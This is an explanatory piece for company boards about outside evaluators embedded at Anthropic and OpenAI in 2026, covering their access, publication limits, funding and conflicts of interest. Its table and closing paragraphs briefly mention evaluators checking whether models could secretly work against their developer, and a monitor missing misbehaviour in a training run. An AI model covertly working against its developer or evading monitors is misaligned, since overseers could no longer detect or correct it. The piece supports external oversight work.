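Companies have made the most progress with the third layer. Outsiders used to test a model mainly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing then is too late, because a model can do harm while only the company is using it. It adds that many risks depend on the "procedures, controls, and norms" around a model as much as on the model itself. Those norms are close to what a board means by safety culture, and nobody can test for them from outside the company.

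In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, quoted two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

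The talks then moved quickly. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work inside the company. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. By early December, the arrangements were as follows.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | A limit on its work |
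|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (owned by Accenture) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Works for a business partner of Anthropic |
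| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

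METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what a director would want. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may dispute the redactions in public without revealing what they cover. METR's work includes examining the company's practices, so it could in principle report that staff skip a review when a deadline is near.

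OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unapproved employee therefore couldn't discuss a worry about her manager with them without OpenAI knowing. Few employees are likely to come forward on those terms so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom blamed their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

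Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which let Apollo state that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Management can still filter the report, but readers can see where it did, which they can't in an ordinary board pack.

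Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. What staff write to each other is closer to a company's real assumptions than anything they say in an interview, but they might have their frankest conversations elsewhere if they knew outsiders were reading their messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and their work is valuable, but that it falls well short of what Altman promised.

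The companies also choose their evaluators, and some have financial ties to them. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. Nonprofit evaluators, by contrast, have difficulty finding funding. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a CNBC report, Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay for such work.

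No published report from this embedded work had come to light by early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in mid-November, describes a six-week pilot, so the fieldwork could not have ended before late December. Apollo's four months of work will last until about mid-March 2027.

Directors may learn less about culture than they hope from even good reports, because most of these assessments cover models and the software that monitors them. A finding that a monitor missed half of the misbehaviour in a training run would be alarming, but it would not show whether an engineer had noticed and kept quiet. To find that out, directors will have to ask the evaluators, who will have spent months alongside the staff involved.

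The board can also ask for more than the public gets. Companies redact reports to keep secrets from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to their own directors. A committee could require the full text at the same time as management receives it, then meet the evaluators without executives present. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Directors can give the findings more influence by refusing to approve the next release until management has answered each one in writing.
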